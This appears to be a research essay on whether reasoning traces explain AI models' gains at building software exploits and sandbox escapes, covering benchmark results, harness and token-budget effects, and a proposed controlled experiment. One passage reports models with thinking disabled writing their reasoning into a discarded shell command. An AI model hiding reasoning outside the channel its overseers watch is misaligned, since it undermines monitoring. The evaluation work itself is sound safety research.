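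The zeros in the table are also consistent with a small chance of success. Opus 4.7 gained a capability inside the sandbox in 24 attempts and never went further. If its real chance of going further were one in ten, there would still be about an 8 per cent chance of 24 failures in a row. The results do rule out a chance anywhere near Mythos Preview's 41 per cent.

A later experiment shows that some models could get further than their scores suggested. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, gave two openly available models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, up to 2,000 turns on each flaw. Both models ended more than 90 per cent of their attempts early by declaring that they had finished or could get no further. Neither model gained full control on any of the 21 flaws where Mythos Preview had.

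The researchers then changed the harness so that it prompted a model to continue whenever it stopped. If the model stopped too often, the harness had it summarise its work and start again from the summary. With the same weights, DeepSeek now gained full control on two of the 21 flaws and MiMo on five. MiMo's average score, counting partial credit, rose from 32 to 67 per cent. GPT-5.5 had scored 59 per cent on these flaws and Mythos Preview 91 per cent, each with 300 turns.

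This weakens one of Lee and Brumley's conclusions. They argued that the public models lacked the necessary reasoning rather than budget, because failed attempts often ended well before the 300-turn limit. But a model may stop early because it misclassifies the task as impossible. They also wrote that each new stage takes about ten times as many turns as the last, yet in their data Mythos Preview needed an average of 63 turns to reach the flaw, 139 to gain its first capability inside the sandbox and 206 to gain its first beyond it.

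Longer runs don't remove Mythos Preview's advantage, since MiMo had more than six times as many turns and still scored much lower. Both open models came out after Lee and Brumley had published the public models' transcripts, so they may have learned from them. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can score zero at the upper stages and still have an ability that appears with a different harness. The jump in ExploitBench therefore seems to come from both a broad improvement in skill and greater persistence within 300 turns.

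### Why a jump would not settle the question about traces

The models before and after these jumps all write reasoning traces, including the earlier ones, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol. So having traces can't explain why Mythos Preview or Astra did better, although better traces might. Epoch AI's trend has the same limitation because it begins in early 2025, when reasoning models already existed. It can show that a reasoning model was ahead of the trend, but not whether the introduction of reasoning traces changed the rate of progress.

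A smooth trend wouldn't be evidence against traces as the cause either. Reinforcement learning could make a model's written reasoning slightly more reliable with each release, and the 20-step example shows how such small gains could produce a sudden rise in finished exploits. Larger pretraining runs or better harnesses could produce the same curve.

Astra's results make it less likely that newer models succeed because they write more. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. Contamination complicates this result, since recalling a known flaw takes less reasoning than exploiting an unfamiliar one. But Astra also beat Sol on the recent V8 flaws while writing far fewer tokens.

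Kang and colleagues came closer to testing whether what a model writes affects how far it gets. They noticed that the models' summaries often declared a capability impossible, and that attempts with such summaries tended to get less far. They therefore instructed the models to write that they had not yet found a way, and to keep such conclusions separate from established facts. When they removed this instruction, DeepSeek's average fell from 6.65 to 6.14 of the 16 capabilities, and the number of attempts that got beyond the sandbox fell from 14 to 10 out of 63.

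A difference of four attempts could easily be chance, and a summary isn't the same as a reasoning trace. But this comparison changed only the instructions for writing the summary and kept the model's weights, tools and turn limit the same. The comparisons between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and between Sol and Astra, have no such control.

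## How to measure what reasoning adds

None of those comparisons tests the same model with and without its reasoning trace while keeping everything else the same. A search found no study that does this on a test of exploit development. Several come close, either by switching thinking on and off at an earlier stage of the work or by varying how many tokens a model may use on a whole attack.

### Thinking on and off

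Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran four models with thinking on and off on 300 tasks from *CyberGym*, a benchmark in which a model has to trigger a known flaw in a codebase. All runs used the same harness and limit of 100 iterations. GPT-5 solved 7.7 per cent of the tasks (about 23) at its "minimal" reasoning setting and 22.0 per cent (66) at its "high" setting. Qwen3-235B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 improved only slightly with thinking on.

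The settings may explain part of this contrast. The researchers gave the Claude models a thinking budget of 2,048 tokens, which is small for codebases with a median length of about 387,000 lines, and they list no thinking budget for GPT-5. Users can also turn thinking off completely in the three models that gained little, so their training presumably prepared them to work without it. For GPT-5, the researchers instead reduced the reasoning effort to minimal. In any case, a trace could matter more or less in the later stages of building an exploit.

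Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Test*, varied reasoning and feedback in the same experiment. They picked 60 points in real programs where the code can go one of two ways, and asked an agent for an input that sends the program down a particular branch. In one version, the agent could check how close each input came. In the other, it had to work from the source code without that check. GLM-5.1 attempted all 60 tasks in both versions at three levels of reasoning effort:

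| Reasoning effort | Passed with feedback | Passed without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 | 4 |
| Medium | 17 | 2 |
| High | 23 | 11 |

Going from low to high effort added eight passes with feedback and seven without, so extra reasoning seems to have helped about equally in both versions. But the model attempted each task only once. If the four results are treated as independent, the two gains differ by one task, give or take about 12, so the real difference could be large in either direction. In a separate run at the default effort, GLM-5.1 passed 14 tasks with feedback and one without. Both figures are lower than the corresponding figures at all three effort settings, although the default is presumably one of those settings.

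### Larger budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) varies the total number of tokens a model can use, rather than how much it reasons. Its test is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps with up to 100 million tokens, and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. AISI ran several older models 10 or 15 times with limits of up to 10 million tokens but only five times with higher limits, so their results at the higher limits are less certain.

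*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that performance rose log-linearly with computation across seven models. Each tenfold increase in computation improved performance by roughly the same amount, with no plateau observed. About 8 per cent of AISI's narrower security tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, so a test with a smaller budget would have recorded them as failures.

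A token budget covers everything an agent does, including its reasoning trace, so AISI's curves show what computation as a whole adds rather than what reasoning alone adds.

It also matters whether testers set the token budget or only observe how many tokens agents use. Lu and Chen (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, examined the records of 200 CyberGym runs by four agents and found that using more tokens didn't consistently bring better results. This doesn't contradict AISI, because an agent that is stuck on a hard flaw keeps using tokens, so longer runs can fail more often even if a larger budget would help every agent. To measure the effect of a larger budget, testers have to set the budget themselves and give the same agent the same tasks at each level.

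How much extra computation helps may depend on feedback. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, AISI found that it helps most where agents can check their own work, such as by testing an exploit, and barely helps where feedback is missing or late. On a medical benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within the standard budget. These results suggest that reasoning and feedback reinforce each other, but medical questions differ from exploits in many other ways. SWE-Test avoids that problem by using the same tasks with and without feedback, and it found no clear sign that the two reinforce each other.

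### Curves by reasoning effort

AI companies often plot scores against a model's reasoning effort or the number of tokens it writes. OpenAI does this for several security tests in its system card for Astra. These curves have the advantage of comparing a model with itself, but they can't show what more reasoning adds if the score is already at the maximum, as Astra's is on ExploitBench.

Other fields have cleaner experiments. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) varies only the effort setting on programming and terminal tasks, keeping the tasks, prompts and harness the same. Security researchers could copy this design. The study's main weakness is that it ran each agent task only once per effort level, though it estimates the resulting uncertainty from four repeated runs on another benchmark.

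Changing only the effort setting can change more than the trace. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that on one benchmark, higher effort made agents write more while taking about the same number of turns. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, they also took more turns. If higher effort also led to more turns in exploit development, agents would test the program more as well as reason more, and either could raise the score.

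More reasoning can also lower a model's score. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), where agents train other language models, GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored best at medium effort. At high effort it used almost twice as many tokens, so it more often had to compress its earlier work to fit into its context window. The researchers think this explains the lower score. GPT-5.3 Codex, however, did better at high effort than at medium. A plot of score against reasoning effort therefore partly measures how well a model and its harness handle long transcripts.

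### Why two released models can't settle the question

In the CyberGym study, Wang and colleagues also had two models search 431 open-source projects for unknown flaws. GPT-5, with high reasoning effort, found 22 that the researchers could confirm, and GPT-4.1, which doesn't write a trace before answering, found seven. The trace may not explain the whole difference, because GPT-5 is also a newer model with different training and might have found more flaws than GPT-4.1 even without a trace.

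The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that models with more training computation score higher at any token budget. A model with a tenth of the training computation needs about 10^1.4, or 25, times as much computation when it runs to make up the difference. Giving an old and a new model the same number of tokens therefore doesn't make the comparison fair.

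The harness can matter just as much. In SWE-Test, Kimi-K2.6 passed 35.0 per cent of the tasks with feedback when it ran in Claude Code, 16.7 per cent in Kimi Code and 3.7 per cent in Terminus 2. The weights were the same each time. In Terminus 2, the model typically made more than three times as many tool calls as in Kimi Code and still did worse. A new model that comes with a new harness could therefore show a gain this large that has nothing to do with reasoning.

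Trends across many models also don't isolate the effect of reasoning. The AI Security Institute measured the length of security tasks by how long an expert needs to complete them. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of the tasks models complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months "since reasoning models emerged in late 2024". All the models had the same limit of 2.5 million tokens, but they still differed in size, data and training, so the date when the trend began doesn't show that reasoning caused it.

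### An experiment that would isolate the trace

A better experiment would use one model with the same weights, tools and tasks throughout, and change only what it may write before each action:

| Condition | What the model writes before an action | What it tests, compared with the full trace |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Whatever it normally would | – |
| Shortened trace | A fixed share of its usual length | Whether the later reasoning helps |
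| Filler | Meaningless tokens of the same length | Whether the words matter |
| No trace | Nothing | What the trace adds in total |

The model would do each task in all four conditions, with and without tool feedback, which makes eight arms. Without feedback, it could read the code but couldn't run the program before submitting its exploit.

Ballon and colleagues provide a template for cutting and replacing traces, but their models only had to answer one question. An agent's first action affects everything it sees later, so changing one trace can change the rest of the run. Researchers could apply a condition, such as cutting the trace, at every step to measure its effect on the final result. Or they could copy the conversation and the program in the middle of a run, change one trace in the copy, and let both versions continue to see whether that piece of reasoning mattered.

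*Computation* has to be equal as well, because a model without a trace costs less per attempt. Suppose an attempt takes 100,000 tokens with a trace and succeeds 10 per cent of the time, while an attempt without one takes 25,000 tokens and succeeds 3 per cent of the time. A budget of 400,000 tokens buys four attempts of the first kind or 16 of the second:

with traces: 1 − 0.90⁴ = 34 per cent

without traces: 1 − 0.97¹⁶ = 39 per cent

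The trace more than triples the success rate per attempt, yet the same amount of computation produces slightly more successes without it. Researchers should therefore compare results at equal numbers of attempts, to show what the trace does, and at equal computation, to show whether it justifies the extra computation. They should also set a large total budget. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security firm Irregular conclude that testers need large budgets to understand what recent models can do.

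*New vulnerabilities* reduce the risk that a model remembers the answer. Using the same weights in every condition doesn't remove this risk, because a trace might help the model recall a published exploit, which would look like a benefit of reasoning. Checking for a drop in scores on newer flaws can also miss memorised answers. GPT-4.1 succeeded on 9.7 per cent of the CyberGym flaws from before its knowledge cutoff and on 5.6 per cent of the later ones. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 142 later flaws, the test would probably have missed even a fairly large effect.

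Even when a test uses new flaws, a model may exploit a flaw other than the intended one. On OpenAI's set of V8 flaws from June to August 2026, Astra found and used two other, previously unknown flaws. Researchers should count such exploits separately, as ExploitGym does.

*Partial credit* shows where reasoning helps. In SWE-Test, an agent can fail by never reaching the right function, or by reaching it without meeting the branch condition. With feedback, GLM-5.1 reached the function in 47 tasks at low effort and 46 at high effort. It passed 32 per cent of those tasks at low effort and 50 per cent at high effort. More reasoning therefore seems to have helped it meet the condition, but not reach the function more often. ExploitGym gives no credit for such partial progress, which it lists as a limitation. ExploitBench would suit the experiment better because it measures 16 capabilities.

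The researchers would also need flaws that someone can exploit. According to Epoch AI, ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70 per cent of its vulnerabilities allow full success. The others add failures to every arm and make any effect of the trace harder to see. Refusals can do the same. GPT-5.4 refused to continue on 36 ExploitGym tasks for safety reasons, and a model might refuse more or less often when it has room to reason. Refusals shouldn't count as failures of skill, because they don't show whether the model could have exploited the flaw.

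The experiment would cost about $200,000, which AI companies could easily afford. Eight arms with 100 tasks and five attempts at each task make 4,000 attempts, and GPT-5.5 averaged about $50 per attempt on ExploitBench. Outsiders could run the experiment on open models, but they would find it harder to replace the traces of closed ones.

### What the results might look like

Suppose the researchers first compare a full trace with no trace, and get these numbers of working exploits from 100 tasks in each arm:

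| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | 2 | 10 |
| Full trace | 6 | 30 |

The trace adds four exploits without feedback and 20 with it. The difference between these two gains is the interaction:

30 − 10 − 6 + 2 = 16

If the two effects simply added up, the trace would contribute four exploits and feedback eight, for a total of 14 with both. The other 16 appear only when the model has both.

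The trace triples the number of exploits both with and without feedback, so it is less clear whether it works differently with feedback. The interaction is 16 exploits in absolute terms, but there is none in the ratios. To estimate how many systems are at risk, researchers should use the absolute figure. If they are studying whether the model uses its reasoning differently when it gets feedback, they should also look at the ratios, which give no sign of it here. They should choose a scale in advance, since these results would let them report either a strong interaction or none.

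A hundred tasks is also a fairly small sample. If each task is attempted once and the results are independent, the interaction has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 12, so it could be from 4 to 28. The gain of four exploits without feedback has a margin of about 5, so it could easily be due to chance. Attempting each task five times would reduce the margins, but attempting 500 different tasks once each would reduce them more, because one unusually easy flaw can produce five successes when its task is repeated.

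Even if the result held up, it would describe only one model. To test whether the trace explains an improvement from one model to another, researchers would have to run every arm of the experiment on both. Suppose the newer model builds 60 more exploits than the older one when both write traces, and 50 more when neither does. Most of its lead then doesn't depend on the trace. If the lead instead fell from 60 to 5 without traces, most of it would depend on the trace, although the newer model might simply have learned to rely more heavily on its trace.

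### When "off" isn't off

Turning off a model's thinking mode doesn't necessarily stop it from reasoning in text. Ronacher reports that some older models with thinking disabled wrote their reasoning into a command for the computer and told the computer to discard the output. The command did nothing useful, but the text stayed in the model's context, where later forward passes could use it. If a model does this, comparing its results with thinking on and off partly compares reasoning in two different places.

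The effect of turning thinking off depends on how a developer does it. According to Ronacher, some software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning before the model writes anything, so the model continues as if it had already finished reasoning. Agents can still reason in code comments, file names, notes to themselves or the text around a tool call. Researchers could search the logs for such text or limit what the model may write in each place. They can't remove all of it, because an agent that builds an exploit has to write code, and even plain code records intermediate results.

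Conversely, a model may reason very little even with reasoning turned on. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested models on writing secure configuration code for computer systems. Although the models had a generous allowance for thinking, the median trace was 29 tokens on simple tasks and 151 on complex ones, where the median reply was 18,533 tokens long. Thinking still reduced security problems by about 13 per cent on the simple tasks, but *Compared to What?* warns that if a model hardly reasoned, a modest effect doesn't prove reasoning is unhelpful. An exploit experiment should therefore report how many reasoning tokens the model produced in each arm.

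Effort settings can also change a model's instructions. Ronacher shows that one program for running DeepSeek's model sets maximum effort by adding a paragraph that instructs the model to be very thorough and to test its logic against every possible path. This instruction might make a model work longer or give up less easily, even if its trace contributed nothing. To separate the effect of the instruction from that of the trace, the researchers could keep the instruction in every arm and restrict only the trace.

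A harder problem is that reinforcement learning may have trained a model to rely on its trace for difficult steps, so that without one it could do worse than a model that never learned to write traces. This may have happened on CyberGym, where GPT-5 at minimal effort succeeded on 7.7 per cent of all 1,507 tasks and the older GPT-4.1 on 9.4 per cent. If so, part of GPT-5's large gain at high effort came from removing this handicap, and the gain overstates what reasoning would add to a model that can do without it.

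Researchers could reduce this problem by training two copies of the same pretrained model with the same amount of computation, one to write traces and the other to act without them. Neither copy would then have to work in an unfamiliar way. But the copies would have different weights, so comparing them would measure what training with traces makes possible. Switching off the trace in a finished model instead measures how much that model depends on it. Both results would be useful, and they could be quite different.

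Newer models may also do more of their reasoning before they write. In OpenAI's system card, AISI reports that, without a trace, GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% chance of solving mathematics problems that take a person 3.6 minutes. Astra had the same chance on problems that take 30.9 minutes, though AISI warns that contamination may have inflated Astra's result. Removing the trace would therefore take less reasoning away from Astra than from Sol. If Astra then lost fewer exploits, that would show that it depended less on written reasoning, but it might still depend just as much on reasoning overall.

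### Results that would refute each claim

The claim that newer models are "qualitatively different" had three possible meanings, each of which needs its own test:

| Claim | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The newer model can compute something the older one can't | Both follow ever longer lists of swaps, without tools but with as much writing as they like | The older model is accurate on every length that the newer one can handle |
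| The newer model can exploit flaws that the older one can't at any affordable cost | The older model attempts those flaws with the same tools and an agreed budget | The older model exploits them within that budget |
| The newer model works by a different procedure | Researchers change the traces and tool results of both models in the same ways | Both respond in the same ways, including when they fail |

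If the older model fails the first test even though it can write out steps, researchers should check whether it lost track of a written step or never wrote it. Mistakes in writing the steps would point to poor training rather than a limit on what the older model can compute. The test covers only the lengths researchers try, so failure wouldn't prove that the older model could never succeed.

The second claim is about exploits directly, and a single success can refute it for a particular flaw. Failures are weaker evidence. If the chance of success per attempt is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce such a streak at least 5 per cent of the time satisfies

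(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So pn is about 3, which gives the rule

95 per cent upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

After 300 failures, for example, the chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 1 per cent. At that rate, another 300 attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one success.

Testers therefore need a great many failures to show that a model can't exploit a flaw. Suppose an attacker can afford 1,000 attempts. To conclude that these would together have at most a 5 per cent chance of producing an exploit, testers would need to see nearly 60,000 failures, which would cost about $3 million per flaw at $50 per attempt. For most flaws, testers can realistically show only that success is rare.

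When the attempts cover many different tasks, the rule bounds only the average success rate. Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 each made one attempt at each of ExploitGym's 193 kernel flaws and exploited none. The upper bound on each model's average success rate is 3/193, or about 1.6 per cent, well below the 11 per cent that GPT-5.5 achieved. But a model could have a much better chance on a few of the flaws and no chance on the rest. If only about 65 per cent of the kernel flaws are exploitable, as Epoch AI assumes for the whole benchmark, only about 125 of the attempts could have succeeded, and the bound for those rises to 2.4 per cent. The bound also applies only to the model in that harness, with those instructions and that time limit. Kang and colleagues' experiment showed that a model that never succeeds in one harness can succeed in another.

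Testing for a different procedure is the hardest of the three. In the ExploitGym study, Wang and colleagues found 91 flaws that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exploited, 56 that only Mythos Preview exploited and 26 that only GPT-5.5 exploited. They take this as a sign that the models may use "qualitatively different exploitation strategies". However, each model had only one attempt at each task, so some of the difference could be due to chance. If two identical models each had a 70 per cent chance of exploiting each of 160 flaws, both would exploit about 78 of them, and each would exploit about 34 that the other missed.

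The harness alone can also change which tasks a model solves. CyberGym tested GPT-4.1 in four harnesses and found similar success rates, but 18.4 per cent of the tasks were solved in at least one harness, nearly twice as many as in the best one alone. Two models that solve different tasks therefore don't necessarily use different procedures.

Changing the input while the model works would give better evidence. For instance, researchers could save a run just after the model has written down why its last test failed, then replace that explanation with a plausible but wrong one. If the newer model corrects the explanation to match the tool result while the older one follows it, they are handling evidence differently. If both correct it about equally often, this test gives no reason to think that their procedures differ. Researchers should repeat the test at many points, and also with filler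 in place of the explanation, because a single false explanation might mislead one model more than the other.
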